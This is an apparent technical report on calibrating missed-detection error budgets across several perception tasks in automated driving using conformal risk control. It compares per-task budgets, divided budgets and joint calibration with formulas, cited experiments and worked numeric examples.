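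A recent experiment shows that the choice of which quantity to calibrate can greatly change how many boxes are kept. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, used COCO photographs containing pedestrians, vehicles or traffic-related objects. They ranked each photograph's boxes by confidence and calibrated how many to keep from the top of the list. An object counted as found if a box of the right class covered at least 60% of its area. With a 90% target, their method found 90.0% of objects and kept 12.4 boxes per photograph. A more conventional calibration, based on the largest gap between predicted and actual coverage at any list length, found 95.2% but kept 82.8 boxes.

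A fixed, uncalibrated threshold of 0.05 found 88.8% of objects with 10.3 boxes, so it was about as efficient as the calibrated method. But nobody could have known beforehand that 0.05 would come so close to the target. The result also depended on what counted as finding an object. The same threshold found 89.9% when a box had to cover half of the object and 86.5% when it had to cover 70%.

These figures are shares of objects, so crowded frames count for more than they do elsewhere in this report, where the miss rate is an average over frames. The guarantee also requires objects to be exchangeable. That is harder to defend than assuming exchangeable frames, because objects in the same frame share its light and weather.

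### Budgets that no threshold can meet

Two of the five detectors in the railway study could not meet the 10% limit at any margin, because in some frames they reported no box to enlarge. Lowering the fixed threshold of 0.3 might have recovered some of those signals, but a lower threshold is not always enough. When Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, between 11% and 18% of objects still had no matching box, so no choice of threshold could certify a 10% limit.

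The lowest possible budget follows from the calibration rule. If $m_0$ is the average loss over $n$ calibration frames at the most permissive threshold, and the largest possible loss is 1, the budget must satisfy

$$\alpha \ge \frac{n\,m_0 + 1}{n+1}.$$

With 100 frames and $m_0 = 0.11$, the smallest budget is 11.9%. With 1,000 frames it is 11.1%, and more data can never bring it below 11%. For a detector that misses nothing, the formula reduces to the earlier minimum of $1/(n+1)$.

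Objects that the detector never proposes also break the theorem's condition on the most permissive threshold, which weakens the guarantee a little. The proof still works for the calibration sets on which some threshold passes. If these make up a share $p$ of all calibration sets, the expected loss on a new frame, given that a threshold passed, is at most $\alpha/p$. With a 20% budget and $p = 0.95$, this bound is 21.1%. The difference matters mainly when the budget is close to the detector's limit.

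A developer in this position can either get a better detector or change the definition of a miss. Retraining on railway signals made the 10% limit attainable for both detectors that had failed, though YOLOv5m then needed very large boxes. Bao and colleagues changed the definition by leaving out objects that fill less than a thousandth of the image. That may be reasonable for distant cars, but the developer then has to explain in the safety case why missing them is harmless.

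A task's inability to meet its missed-detection budget is good evidence for calibrating each task separately. The failure shows which component is not good enough, and no other task's success can compensate for it.

### Losses for lanes and drivable area

For lane lines, the natural loss is the share of true lane pixels that the network leaves unmarked. If $Y$ is the set of true lane pixels and $C(\tau)$ the set of pixels with scores of at least $\tau$, the loss is

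$$L(\tau) = 1 - \frac{|C(\tau) \cap Y|}{|Y|}.$$

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives this loss and the matching threshold rule for any task that sorts pixels into two classes. The threshold can go down to zero, so any budget can be met with enough calibration frames. A very poor lane network therefore meets its budget by marking far too many pixels as lane, and its weakness shows up only as false alarms.

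For drivable area, the dangerous error is marking a ditch as road. If $Y$ is now the true drivable surface, the loss is the fraction of pixels outside $Y$ that fall in $C(\tau)$. This loss falls as the threshold rises, so the rule is reversed and selects the lowest threshold that passes. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) tests a related method on polyp images. The method shrinks the marked region, by raising the threshold or trimming the region's edges, until the proportion of wrongly marked pixels in a new image is very likely to be below a chosen limit.

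The choice of denominator can make such a bound nearly worthless. Suppose 600,000 pixels of a frame are not drivable, most of them sky and buildings. A strip of pavement covering 6,000 pixels is 1% of that, so the network could mark the entire strip as road and still meet a 1% bound. Counting only the pixels near the edge of the road would probably be more useful.

*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, 2024) applies conformal risk control to Cityscapes, where a network assigns each pixel one of 19 classes. The method lets a pixel carry several labels when the network is unsure, and counts the pixel as missed if the true class is not among them.

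| Budget for missed pixels | Measured share missed | Labels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.23 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.00 |

The network met a 5% budget without any extra labels. Another test used an all-or-nothing loss, in which a frame fails if too few of its pixels carry the true label. Limiting failures to 1% of frames took 1.21 labels per pixel when a frame needed 95% of its pixels right, and 2.56 when it needed 99%.

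These figures all combine every class in the frame. Pedestrians fill few pixels, so a network could miss most of them and still keep the combined miss rate within 1%. Mossina and colleagues suggest weighting classes differently, or limiting the guarantee to priority classes such as pedestrians and cyclists. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a similar choice for groups of images, where one can control the miss rate in each group or its average over the groups. It argues for the average, which allows low miss rates in some groups to offset a high rate in another.

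### What separate bounds imply for the vehicle

Suppose the budgets are 2% for pedestrians, 5% for traffic lights and 10% for lane lines, and each task meets its own. By the relations in the previous section, the weighted miss rate with equal weights is at most 5.7%. The expected worst task loss and the pooled miss rate are each at most 17%, the sum of the budgets. The any-miss rate is also at most 17% if every loss is all-or-nothing, but otherwise the budgets give no useful limit on it.

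Classes within one detector are easier to combine than separate tasks. Each object belongs to exactly one class, so a detector that finds 90% of the objects in every class finds 90% of all objects. But every task can fail on the same frame, so the tasks' budgets have to be added together.

Adding the bounds does not require the tasks to fail independently, but all the bounds must apply to the same frames. If a supplier reports a 10% miss rate for frames that contain a traffic light, and a fifth of all frames do, that rate contributes only 2% to a sum of rates over all frames. Adding rates from city streets to rates from motorways would give a total that applies to neither. The suppliers also need to agree on what counts as a miss, and the studies above use several definitions.

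High-probability guarantees also weaken when they are combined. If each of three bounds fails for 5% of calibration sets, all three are guaranteed to hold together for only 85% of them.

Someone who favours separate calibration can reply that tasks should be combined in the safety argument. A missed pedestrian and a missed stretch of lane line have different consequences, and a single miss rate for both does not show which one occurred. An engineer who derives component error rates from a crash limit, as Salay and colleagues do, needs separate rates anyway, and adding crash risks is more meaningful than adding misses.

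This reply is sound when error limits are added together, although adding them can be more cautious than necessary. The railway study had the same problem on a small scale, because a box fails if any of its four sides is misplaced. Giving each side a quarter of the 10% error limit produced boxes that covered 96% of detected signals for DiffusionDet, with a stretch of 1.88. Calibrating the largest of the four errors instead gave 92% coverage, closer to the 90% target, and a stretch of 1.53.

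The reply is weaker where only a joint failure of two tasks is dangerous. A car that loses the lane lines might follow the vehicle ahead, so it is in trouble only if it misses that vehicle too. Say each task either succeeds or fails in a frame, and the limits are 10% for lanes and 2% for vehicles. The separate bounds then imply that both tasks fail in at most 2% of frames. Multiplying the limits gives 0.2%, but this is valid only if the failures are independent, and heavy rain can cause both. To justify a figure below 2%, the developer needs frames labeled for both tasks, which separate calibration was meant to make unnecessary.

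## The case for dividing one error budget among the tasks

When each team sets its own limit, the total for the vehicle is the sum of those limits, such as the 17% in the last example. A developer can instead start from the total and divide it among the tasks. If the safety case allows 6% for three tasks, each task might receive 2%, and each team then calibrates its threshold to that share.

### Why the shares give a joint bound

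Let $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ be shares that add up to the total budget $\alpha$. If every task keeps its miss rate within its share, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k L_k\Big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[L_k] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = \alpha .$$

The first inequality is the one given earlier for the expected worst task loss. For all-or-nothing losses, it is the union bound, so the probability that at least one task fails is at most the sum of the tasks' separate failure probabilities. Statisticians call dividing the error budget this way a Bonferroni correction, and they usually make the shares equal. In *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction*, Baheri and Amiri Shahbazi (2025) prove the version for unequal shares.

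The derivation makes no assumption about how failures on different tasks are related. The expected worst task loss stays within 6% whether heavy rain makes all three tasks fail at once or each task fails in its own kind of scene. The same limit applies to the pooled and weighted miss rates, and to the any-miss rate if every team calibrates on an all-or-nothing loss.

If three tasks each fail in 2% of frames, independently of one another, at least one fails in 5.88% of frames, close to the 6% bound given by adding the three rates. If they always fail in the same frames, the true rate is 2%, and the developer has accepted extra false alarms to meet a limit on each task three times stricter than necessary.

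The shares can also cover different kinds of error. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) describes a document search system whose guarantee combines confidence bounds on proportions with tests of error rates. It divides the allowed failure probability equally among all the bounds and tests, because the union bound holds for a mix of the two, however they depend on one another. A vehicle developer could likewise give one share to missed pedestrians and another to ditches marked as road.

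That system divides the probability that a guarantee fails, which requires far fewer calibration examples than dividing the error budget. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* puts the minimum number of examples at roughly $\ln(e/\delta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error budget and $\delta$ is the share of calibration sets for which the guarantee may fail. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that is about 40 examples. Dividing $\delta$ by three, so that three guarantees hold together for 95% of calibration sets, raises the number to 51. Dividing $\alpha$ by three as well raises it to 153.

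Teams can still work independently, as they can with separate limits, once they have agreed on the total error budget, each task's share and the population of frames that every rate refers to. A supplier that delivers a new detector calibrates it to the same share, so the total still holds.

### When one task depends on another

Tasks that run side by side, such as finding pedestrians and marking lanes, need only the ordinary calibration rule, applied to each share. A chain of tasks is harder. The software can read the colour of a traffic light only if the detector kept a box for it, so the error in reading colours depends on a threshold that someone has already fitted to the calibration frames. Sequential Conformal Risk Control, which Andéol and colleagues developed after their railway study, handles a chain of this kind inside one object detector:

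1. The confidence step chooses a threshold and discards boxes that score below it.
2. The localization step chooses a margin by which to enlarge the remaining boxes.
3. The classification step chooses a cutoff for class scores, and each remaining box keeps every class label above it.

Localization and classification both depend on the confidence step but not on each other.

The proof of the ordinary rule relied on treating the new frame exactly like the calibration frames. That symmetry breaks if the developer fits a threshold to the calibration frames alone and then reuses them to choose a margin. Fresh frames for the later steps would solve the problem, but at the cost of splitting the data. Andéol and colleagues instead compute two thresholds from the same $n$ frames. Write $R(\tau)$ for the average confidence loss at threshold $\tau$, $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ for the budget of the confidence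 step and $B$ for the largest possible loss. Then

$$\tau_{\text{low}} = \max\Big\{\tau : \frac{nR(\tau)+B}{n+1} \le \alpha_{\text{cnf}}\Big\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = \max\Big\{\tau : \frac{nR(\tau)}{n+1} \le \alpha_{\text{cnf}}\Big\}.$$

The formula for $\tau_{\text{low}}$ assigns the new frame the largest possible loss, while the one for $\tau_{\text{high}}$ assigns it zero loss. With 100 frames, $B = 1$ and a 2% budget, the calibration losses can total at most 1.02 at $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and 2.02 at $\tau_{\text{high}}$. With 2,500 frames, the limits are 49.0 and 50.0, so the two thresholds nearly coincide.

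The vehicle uses $\tau_{\text{low}}$ on new frames, which keeps more boxes, while the developer chooses the margin and the class cutoff at $\tau_{\text{high}}$, which keeps fewer. If the new frame were labelled too, a threshold $\tau^*$ could be computed from all $n+1$ losses, and it would lie between $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$. Since $\tau^*$ treats all the frames alike, the usual argument shows that a margin chosen at $\tau^*$ would keep the expected localization loss within its budget. The real margin is at least as wide, because the developer chose it with fewer boxes available, and the vehicle keeps at least as many boxes as it would at $\tau^*$. Both differences can only reduce the loss. Both thresholds are necessary because using $\tau_{\text{low}}$ in both roles could make the margin too narrow, and using $\tau_{\text{high}}$ in both could leave a new frame with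 too few boxes.

The main theorem bounds the expected localization loss by $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ and the expected classification loss by $\alpha_{\text{cls}}$. It assumes that frames are independent and come from one source, that no loss rises as any setting is relaxed, and that the localization and classification losses reach zero at the most permissive settings. Both $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cls}}$ must also be at least $\alpha_{\text{cnf}} + B/(n+1)$, because there may be no margin wide enough to recover an object whose box the confidence step discarded. For the same reason, the full definition of $R(\tau)$ is the largest of three averages: the confidence loss, the localization loss at the widest margin, and the classification loss with every label kept. The confidence loss is itself bounded by $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ only if the most permissive threshold keeps that loss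 within the budget in every frame.

A corollary then adds the budgets, using $\max(a,b) \le a+b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_{\text{loc}}, L_{\text{cls}})\big] \le \alpha_{\text{loc}} + \alpha_{\text{cls}} .$$

A developer who also wants the maximum to include the confidence loss adds $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ to the total. Since both later budgets must exceed $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$, the confidence step's budget must then be less than a third of the total. In the traffic-light chain, with 1,000 frames and a 1% budget for finding the lights, the budget for reading colours must be at least 1.1%.

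In practice, the localization and classification losses sometimes rise when the threshold falls. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, so a labelled object may be paired with a new box that is closer but has a worse class score. Andéol and colleagues use the same repair as Angelopoulos and colleagues, replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. Some losses can be very large near a threshold of zero, which would make the repaired losses very large at higher thresholds too. Andéol and colleagues therefore discard all boxes with scores below 0.001, a cutoff they fixed without looking at the data.

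### Results on everyday photographs

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, using 2,500 photographs for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They divided a joint limit of 10% into 5% for localization and 5% for classification. The confidence step had a 2% budget outside that total.

The table shows results for the detector DETR under four rules for pairing labelled objects with boxes. Localization loss here is the average share of an object's area that lies outside its enlarged box.

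| Pairing rule | Stretch of boxes | Labels per box | Localization loss | Classification loss | Larger of the two, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.00 | 44.6 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Class score | 13.05 | 1.07 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Mixture of position and class | 1.00 | 13.4 | 5.1% | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| Generalized IoU, an overlap measure | 27.64 | 48.0 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

All four rules meet the joint limit, and the small excesses over 5% are within sampling error. But a box with 45 possible labels gives almost no information about what is in it, and a box stretched 13 times gives little information about where the object is. The usefulness of the output depends on the pairing rule, which the guarantee does not specify.

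The results also depend on the detector. With a joint limit of 20%, YOLOv8x kept 10.1 boxes per photograph, which needed a stretch of 2.56, while DETR kept 14.4, which needed none. At the same limit, pairing by class score reduced DETR's labels to 0.67 per box, so at least a third of its boxes had no label, which a 10% classification budget permits.

Andéol and colleagues call the joint bound "unnecessarily conservative", but their full results for DETR suggest that it is only moderately so. Over all combinations of settings, the larger of the two losses averaged between 7.9% and 10.0% for the 10% limit, and between 15.0% and 19.4% for the 20% limit. In one run with the 20% limit, each loss had a budget of 10%. The localization loss was 10.2%, the classification loss was 7.2%, and the larger of the two averaged 15.4%, which is 4.6 points below the limit. Overlap between the two losses accounts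 for 2.0 points of that gap, and most of the rest comes from the unused classification budget rather than from adding the budgets.

The 2% confidence budget applies to a loss that compares the number of boxes with the number of labelled objects and ignores where the boxes are, so it does not limit missed objects. If a street has three pedestrians and the detector keeps three boxes, all on parked cars, the confidence loss is zero. On COCO, this loss led to 18.9 boxes per photograph, and a stricter version, which counts a photograph as failed if it has even one box too few, led to 26.4. The localization step catches some of these misses because it requires a pedestrian without their own box to lie inside the enlarged box of something else, but this is a weak form of detection, as with the railway signals.

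Andéol and colleagues describe losses that check location but did not test them, because confident boxes in their data usually lay near real objects. In driving, the natural replacement would be the IoU-based loss that Taylor and colleagues used. But Taylor and colleagues' detector left so many objects without a matching box at any usable threshold that no division of a 6% total error budget could have covered them.

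### Choosing the shares

Equal shares are easy to explain and leave nothing to argue about. Shares set by importance allow less error on the tasks whose failures are most dangerous, for example 1% for pedestrians, 2% for traffic lights and 3% for lane lines. Shares set by difficulty allow more error on the tasks that would otherwise need very low thresholds. The joint bound is 6% in each case.

Simple calculus gives the shares that minimise false alarms. Let $F_k(\alpha_k)$ be the average number of false alarms per frame that task $k$ produces when its share is $\alpha_k$. If each $F_k$ falls ever more slowly as the share grows, and every task receives something, the sum of the $F_k$ is smallest when

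$$F_1'(\alpha_1) = F_2'(\alpha_2) = \dots = F_K'(\alpha_K).$$

At that point, moving a little error budget from one task to another no longer reduces the total.

Suppose that the pedestrian detector produces $0.04/\alpha_k$ false alarms per frame, and the traffic-light and lane tasks $0.01/\alpha_k$ each, where $\alpha_k$ is the task's share of the error budget. Equal shares of 2% give 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 false alarms per frame. The best shares are 3%, 1.5% and 1.5%, which give 2.67, only 11% fewer, although one task is four times as hard as the others. Shares by importance, with 1% for pedestrians, give 4.83. The hardest task here is also the most dangerous one to get wrong, so dividing by difficulty gives it the largest share and dividing by importance gives it the smallest. For a safety case, it seems better to cap the shares of the dangerous tasks first and use difficulty only to divide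 what remains.

Baheri and Amiri Shahbazi published a theorem on the best split whose conclusion is the opposite of the calculus above. Their method intersects several prediction sets for the same label, and they want the intersection to be small. They conclude that a set whose size falls quickly as its share grows should receive a smaller share, but their own condition for the optimum implies a larger one. The condition is that $f_k'/f_k$, the relative rate at which set $k$ shrinks, is the same for every set, where $f_k$ is the expected size of set $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its share. If $f_1$ is proportional to $\alpha_1^{-2}$, $f_2$ is proportional to $\alpha_2^{-1}$, and the shares total 9%, the condition gives 6% to the first set, which shrinks faster, and 3% to the second. Reversing the shares doubles the product $f_1 f_2$, which the theorem is supposed to minimise. The proof also assumes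 that the sets are independent and replaces the probability of including each label with an average over labels, so its conclusion is not a safe guide even for intersected prediction sets.

In *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also intersect several sets for one label, and they expect the more informative sets to receive larger shares of the error budget. They prove that choosing the shares from data brings the average set size close to the smallest possible as the data grow. This result does not apply directly to perception tasks, which have separate outputs whose false alarms add up, but the paper's analysis of how choosing the shares from data affects the guarantee does apply.

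If the developer picks the shares that look best on the calibration frames, the guarantee no longer holds exactly, because the search tends to pick shares that look good only because those frames happened to be easy for one task. Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in coverage is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\log(Kn)/n}$. In simulations with 100 to 600 examples and a 90% target, coverage fell slightly short in two of three settings, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. Choosing the shares on one part of the data and calibrating on the other restored the exact guarantee.

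Using separate frames to choose the shares can lower the limit on calibration loss only slightly. With 1,000 labelled frames and a 2% share, a task's average calibration loss can be at most 1.90%. If the developer uses 200 of those frames to choose the shares, the limit on the remaining 800 is 1.88%. The developer can also choose the shares using frames from development work, provided that they are not in the calibration set. A team that discovers during calibration that it cannot meet its share cannot simply borrow from another team, because changing the shares at that point makes them depend on the calibration data. The teams would then need fresh frames. A trial run on development frames would reveal most such problems earlier.

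### What division costs in data and false alarms

Each task has to pay the small-sample correction separately. With a total of 6%, three equal shares and 100 calibration frames, the average loss allowed for each task is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 101 - 1}{100} = 0.0102 .$$

The three tasks together may therefore have an average loss of 0.0306. If the developer calibrated the worst task loss directly against the undivided 6%, its average could be as high as 0.0506. In general, the division costs $(K-1)B/n$, which disappears as the calibration set grows:

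| Calibration frames | Allowed loss per task at 2% | Three tasks together | Undivided 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.0408 |
| 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0306 | 0.0506 |
| 1,000 | 0.0190 | 0.0571 | 0.0591 |
| 10,000 | 0.0199 | 0.0597 | 0.0599 |

If three tasks share a 6% error budget equally, no threshold can meet a task's 2% share with fewer than 49 frames, and with exactly 49 the task must miss nothing. *A level is not a rank* (2026), an audit of conformal prediction software, gives the general minimum as $n \ge 1/\alpha_{\min} - 1$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share. An undivided 6% budget needs 16 frames, any split that gives one task 1% needs at least 99, and ten equal shares need 166. For a 95% guarantee on forecasts over 12 time steps, dividing the budget equally among the steps raises the minimum from 19 calibration examples to 239. The audit also found that the Bonferroni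 routine in sktime, a forecasting library, omits the small-sample correction, so a budget divided correctly on paper may still be implemented incorrectly in software.

These minimums apply to each task's own calibration set, so developers have another reason to divide the budget unequally. If the traffic-light team has only 100 labelled frames, raising its share from 2% to 3% roughly doubles its allowed average loss, from 0.0102 to 0.0203. Taking that percentage point from a pedestrian team with 10,000 frames cuts that team's allowed loss by about half, but the correction uses almost none of its remaining share.

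More data does not remove the waste that arises when tasks fail together. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) tested an equal split of the error budget on database queries that follow three links in a row, with a neural network guessing links missing from the database. Queries allowed to miss 50% of the correct answers missed 34%. Those allowed to miss 10% missed 2.4%, about a quarter of the budget, and only 23% of the answers they returned were correct. Wrong answers at one link led to more wrong answers at the next. This does not happen between tasks that run side by side, so the loss of precision in a vehicle would probably be smaller.

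An equal split of the error budget worked better than giving each stage the full budget in a language pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, set a target of 90% for all three stages being right together. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% achieved only 86.5%, while an equal split achieved 93.4%. Both methods produced prediction sets averaging 1.083 labels, so exceeding the target did not require larger sets in this test. With an 80% target, the equal split reached 88.7%, while a method that calibrates the stages jointly reached only 76.6%.

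In theory, though, a developer with the right data can always do at least as well as a fixed split. *COINS* (2026) presents a method for sequences of predictions and proves that the method's prediction sets are never larger, at any stage, than those from a matching split fixed in advance. Exploiting the overlap between failures requires examples labeled for every stage. A traffic-light supplier whose frames have only traffic-light labels cannot provide those, but it can still meet a 2% share.

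## The case for calibrating the combined error directly

Dividing an error budget protects against the worst case, in which the tasks all fail in different frames. If the safety case sets a limit on the any-miss rate, a developer can measure that rate directly by running every task on the same labelled frames and counting the frames in which at least one task misses something. The developer then relaxes the thresholds until the count is low enough. A frame in which rain causes misses in three tasks counts once instead of three times, and any error allowance one task doesn't use is available to the others.

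A joint limit also protects a planner that relies on different tasks in different frames. It may use the traffic-light detector in one frame and the pedestrian detector in the next, and its choice may depend on their outputs. If at most 6% of frames contain any failure, the task the planner relies on fails in at most 6% of frames, however the planner chooses it. A separate 6% limit on each task doesn't guarantee this, because the planner might rely on each task in the very frames where that task fails.

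*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) simulates an MRI scanner that collects knee data in up to five rounds and stops once a calibrated bound on image distortion is low enough. A bound calibrated separately for each round held less often than intended on the scans that the procedure accepted. Calibrating the five rounds jointly solved the problem.

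### One parameter for all thresholds

Conformal risk control tunes a single number, but each of the three tasks has its own threshold, so the developer decides in advance how the thresholds move together. Let $\tau_k(t)$ be the threshold of task $k$ at position $t$ on a path from the strictest setting, $t=0$, to the most permissive, $t=1$. No threshold may rise as $t$ increases. The developer must also fix the path using frames outside the calibration set, for the same reason that budget shares can't be chosen on calibration frames.

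One natural path keeps the tasks' failure rates equal. On development frames, the developer finds the thresholds at which each task fails in 4% of frames, then 3%, then 2%. The table below shows hypothetical thresholds, and its last column shows the number of frames in which at least one task fails, out of 1,000 in a separate calibration set.

| Failure rate of each task | Pedestrians | Traffic lights | Lane lines | Calibration frames with any failure |
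|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 79 |
| 3% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 58 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 40 |

With a 6% budget, the usual rule allows $0.06 \times 1{,}001 - 1 = 59.06$ failures, so the 3% row passes. Dividing the budget equally among the tasks would allow each task only 19 failures, which requires thresholds slightly below those in the 2% row.

The general rule needs a combined loss for each frame. Let $L_{i,k}$ be the loss of task $k$ in frame $i$, and let

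$$L_i(t) = g_i\big(L_{i,1}(\tau_1(t)), \dots, L_{i,K}(\tau_K(t))\big),$$

where $g_i$ never decreases when one of the task losses increases. Moving along the path lowers every threshold or leaves it alone, so no task loss rises, and neither does the combined loss. The usual rule, applied to the combined losses, then selects the smallest $t$ that passes, and the proof given earlier for one threshold applies without change. If the frames are exchangeable and the most permissive setting keeps the combined loss within the budget, the expected combined loss on a new frame is at most $\alpha$. The tasks may fail together, separately or in any other pattern.

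All four combined rates defined earlier fit this form, because none of them can fall when a task misses more. This is true of the pooled miss rate because the labels fix its denominator, so only the number of misses changes along the path.

For lane lines, a single unmarked pixel would make the whole frame a failure under the any-miss rate. A developer could count a stretch of line as missed only when the network marks less than, say, 80% of its pixels. Lowering the network's detection threshold can't turn a found stretch into a missed one, so the guarantee still holds.

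Joint calibration does not help with objects that a detector never proposes, such as the 11% or more in the tests by Taylor and colleagues. That figure would normally be higher if every frame containing such an object counted as a failure.

### Calibrating the highest score in each frame

With all-or-nothing losses, the rule becomes a matter of sorting. Consider a frame with three pedestrians whose matching boxes score 0.92, 0.40 and 0.15. The pedestrian task misses nothing if its threshold is 0.15 or lower, and this corresponds to some position on the path. The other tasks each need a position too, and the frame as a whole needs the most permissive of them. If $s_k$ is the position that task $k$ needs, then

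$$\max_k s_k \le q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_k \le q \text{ for every task } k .$$

The developer records the highest $s_k$ for each calibration frame, sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 1,000 frames and a 6% budget, this is the 941st value, and the remaining 59 frames need a more permissive setting. This procedure is ordinary conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues extend to graded losses with conformal risk control.

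PASC, the joint method in Kotte's news-text experiment, calibrates the highest of three scores on 1,000 sentences. Each score comes from one stage (finding names, linking them or assigning types) and rises as that stage becomes less confident. If three stages calibrated separately each succeed exactly 90% of the time, the rate at which all three succeed together can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and Kotte's own pipeline reached 86.5%. Kotte motivates PASC by arguing that this joint rate is at most 72.9%, but that figure is $0.9^3$, the rate for independent failures, and not an upper limit.

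With a 90% target, PASC achieved 96.4% on 500 test sentences, three points more than dividing the budget equally. Kotte treats this as an advantage because the prediction sets were no larger. But a method designed to avoid needless caution should land closer to 90%, and PASC's theorem limits the expected rate to 90.1% when no scores are tied. Ties are a plausible reason for the excess, because the typing scores cluster around 0.01 and 0.77, and PASC also achieved exactly 96.4% with a 95% target.

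As reported earlier, PASC fell short of its 80% target. The likely cause is a difference between the calibration and test sentences; ties can't explain the shortfall. When Kotte calibrated the name-finding stage alone at 95%, the stage achieved 90.6% on the test sentences. With the two sets randomly reshuffled, it averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

PASC's scores are a more serious obstacle to using its design for perception. They measure each network's confidence in its own answer, not whether that answer matches the true label. A confident wrong answer counts as a success, so the 96.4% is not the share of sentences that the pipeline gets right. Calibrating a driving system this way would not account for any pedestrian that its detector overlooked. However, the theorem holds for any score, so a developer can use scores based on labelled objects, as in the example with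 three pedestrians.

Some evidence suggests that the joint method is more efficient when calibration data is limited. With 200 calibration sentences, PASC's sets averaged 1.12 labels, compared with 1.27 when the error budget was divided equally, and both methods exceeded the 90% target. With 1,000 sentences, the difference disappeared. The small-sample correction would produce this pattern, because dividing the budget means applying the correction once for each stage.

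### Putting the tasks on one scale

PASC applies the same cutoff to every stage, which works badly if the stages' scores have different ranges. For example, if lane-line scores run up to 0.9 and traffic-light scores only to 0.3, the highest score in a frame nearly always comes from the lane task, and the resulting cutoff is far too permissive for the traffic lights.

Wen and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among the scores for the same task in a separate tuning set. A rank of 0.97 means the score is at least as high as 97% of the tuning scores. They then calibrate the highest rank in each example. For perception tasks, this amounts to the path with equal failure rates.

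The method is called minimax because, with enough data, it makes the highest success rate of any single task as low as the joint target allows, so that no task is more cautious than necessary. If thresholds with success rates of, say, 97%, 95% and 93% meet the joint target, then raising the second and third rates to 97% still meets it and leaves the highest rate unchanged. The method therefore only needs to compare settings at which all the rates are equal, and a single number describes each of those.

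Equal rates may not give the fewest false alarms, and finding a path that does requires a separate search. But ranking makes labeling easier, because each task's ranks depend only on that task's scores, so each tuning frame needs labels for only one task. The joint guarantee also doesn't require the tuning frames to resemble the calibration frames. A traffic-light supplier could therefore rank its scores on its own data, and only the calibration set would need labels for every task.

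Poor tuning data makes the success rates uneven. In a synthetic test with three targets, Wen and colleagues' method needed about 5,000 tuning examples to match another method that scales scores by a predicted range.

The test on real images used knee scans reconstructed from an eighth of the usual measurements. A classifier estimates the probability of five abnormalities from each image. Each estimate gets an interval that should contain the value the classifier would give for the full scan. With 656 tuning images, 1,073 calibration images and a 90% target, all five intervals contained their full-scan values for 90.0% of test images, averaged over 10,000 random splits. At a 95% target, the figure was 95.1%.

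### The closest method for driving

No published method appears to bound missed detections jointly across several driving tasks. The closest is Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets, which produces three sets of possible labels for a road user, one each for its type, location and action. Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues (2025) present the method in *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* and test it on two driving datasets, ROAD and Waymo/ROAD++.

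Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that a knowledge graph records how the labels of different tasks relate. The method builds each task's set of possible labels in sequence and uses the first set to refine the rest. For example, if the first set contains only "pedestrian", the method could remove an action that only vehicles perform. Doula and colleagues report that it keeps the coverage guarantees, with up to 80% less uncertainty (smaller sets) and up to 30% more consistency between tasks than earlier conformal methods.

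The guarantee probably does not cover undetected road users. All three tasks classify a road user that has already been located, and the guarantee concerns the true labels. According to Taylor and colleagues, the guarantee of a related method that Doula tested on ROAD covers only the classes of road users already detected.

The guarantee also may not limit joint errors. Doula and colleagues prove marginal coverage, which means that a set contains the true label at least at the target rate on average. If this holds only for each of the three sets separately, the chance that at least one set is wrong could be as high as the sum of their error rates. Refinement might make the errors coincide more often, because a wrong first set can remove the right labels from the other two.

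### When joint calibration saves anything

If at most 6% of frames may contain a miss in any of three tasks, each task can fail in 2.00% of frames if the failures never coincide, 2.04% if they are independent and 6% if they always coincide. At low error rates, independence therefore allows each task almost no more failures than if the failures never coincided. The difference is larger with a 30% limit, where each task could fail in 11.2% of frames instead of 10%.

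Real failures probably fall between independence and complete overlap. Suppose a share $\rho$ of each task's failures occurs in frames where all $K$ tasks fail, and the remaining failures never coincide. If each task fails in a share $p$ of frames, the any-miss rate is $p\,[K-(K-1)\rho]$. The table applies this formula to three tasks with a 6% budget. Its false-alarm rates come from the invented curves in the previous section, which give $0.06/p$ false alarms per frame across the three tasks.

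| Share of failures common to all tasks | Failure rate allowed per task | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| A quarter | 2.4% | 2.5 |
| Half | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| Three quarters | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| All | 6.0% | 1.0 |

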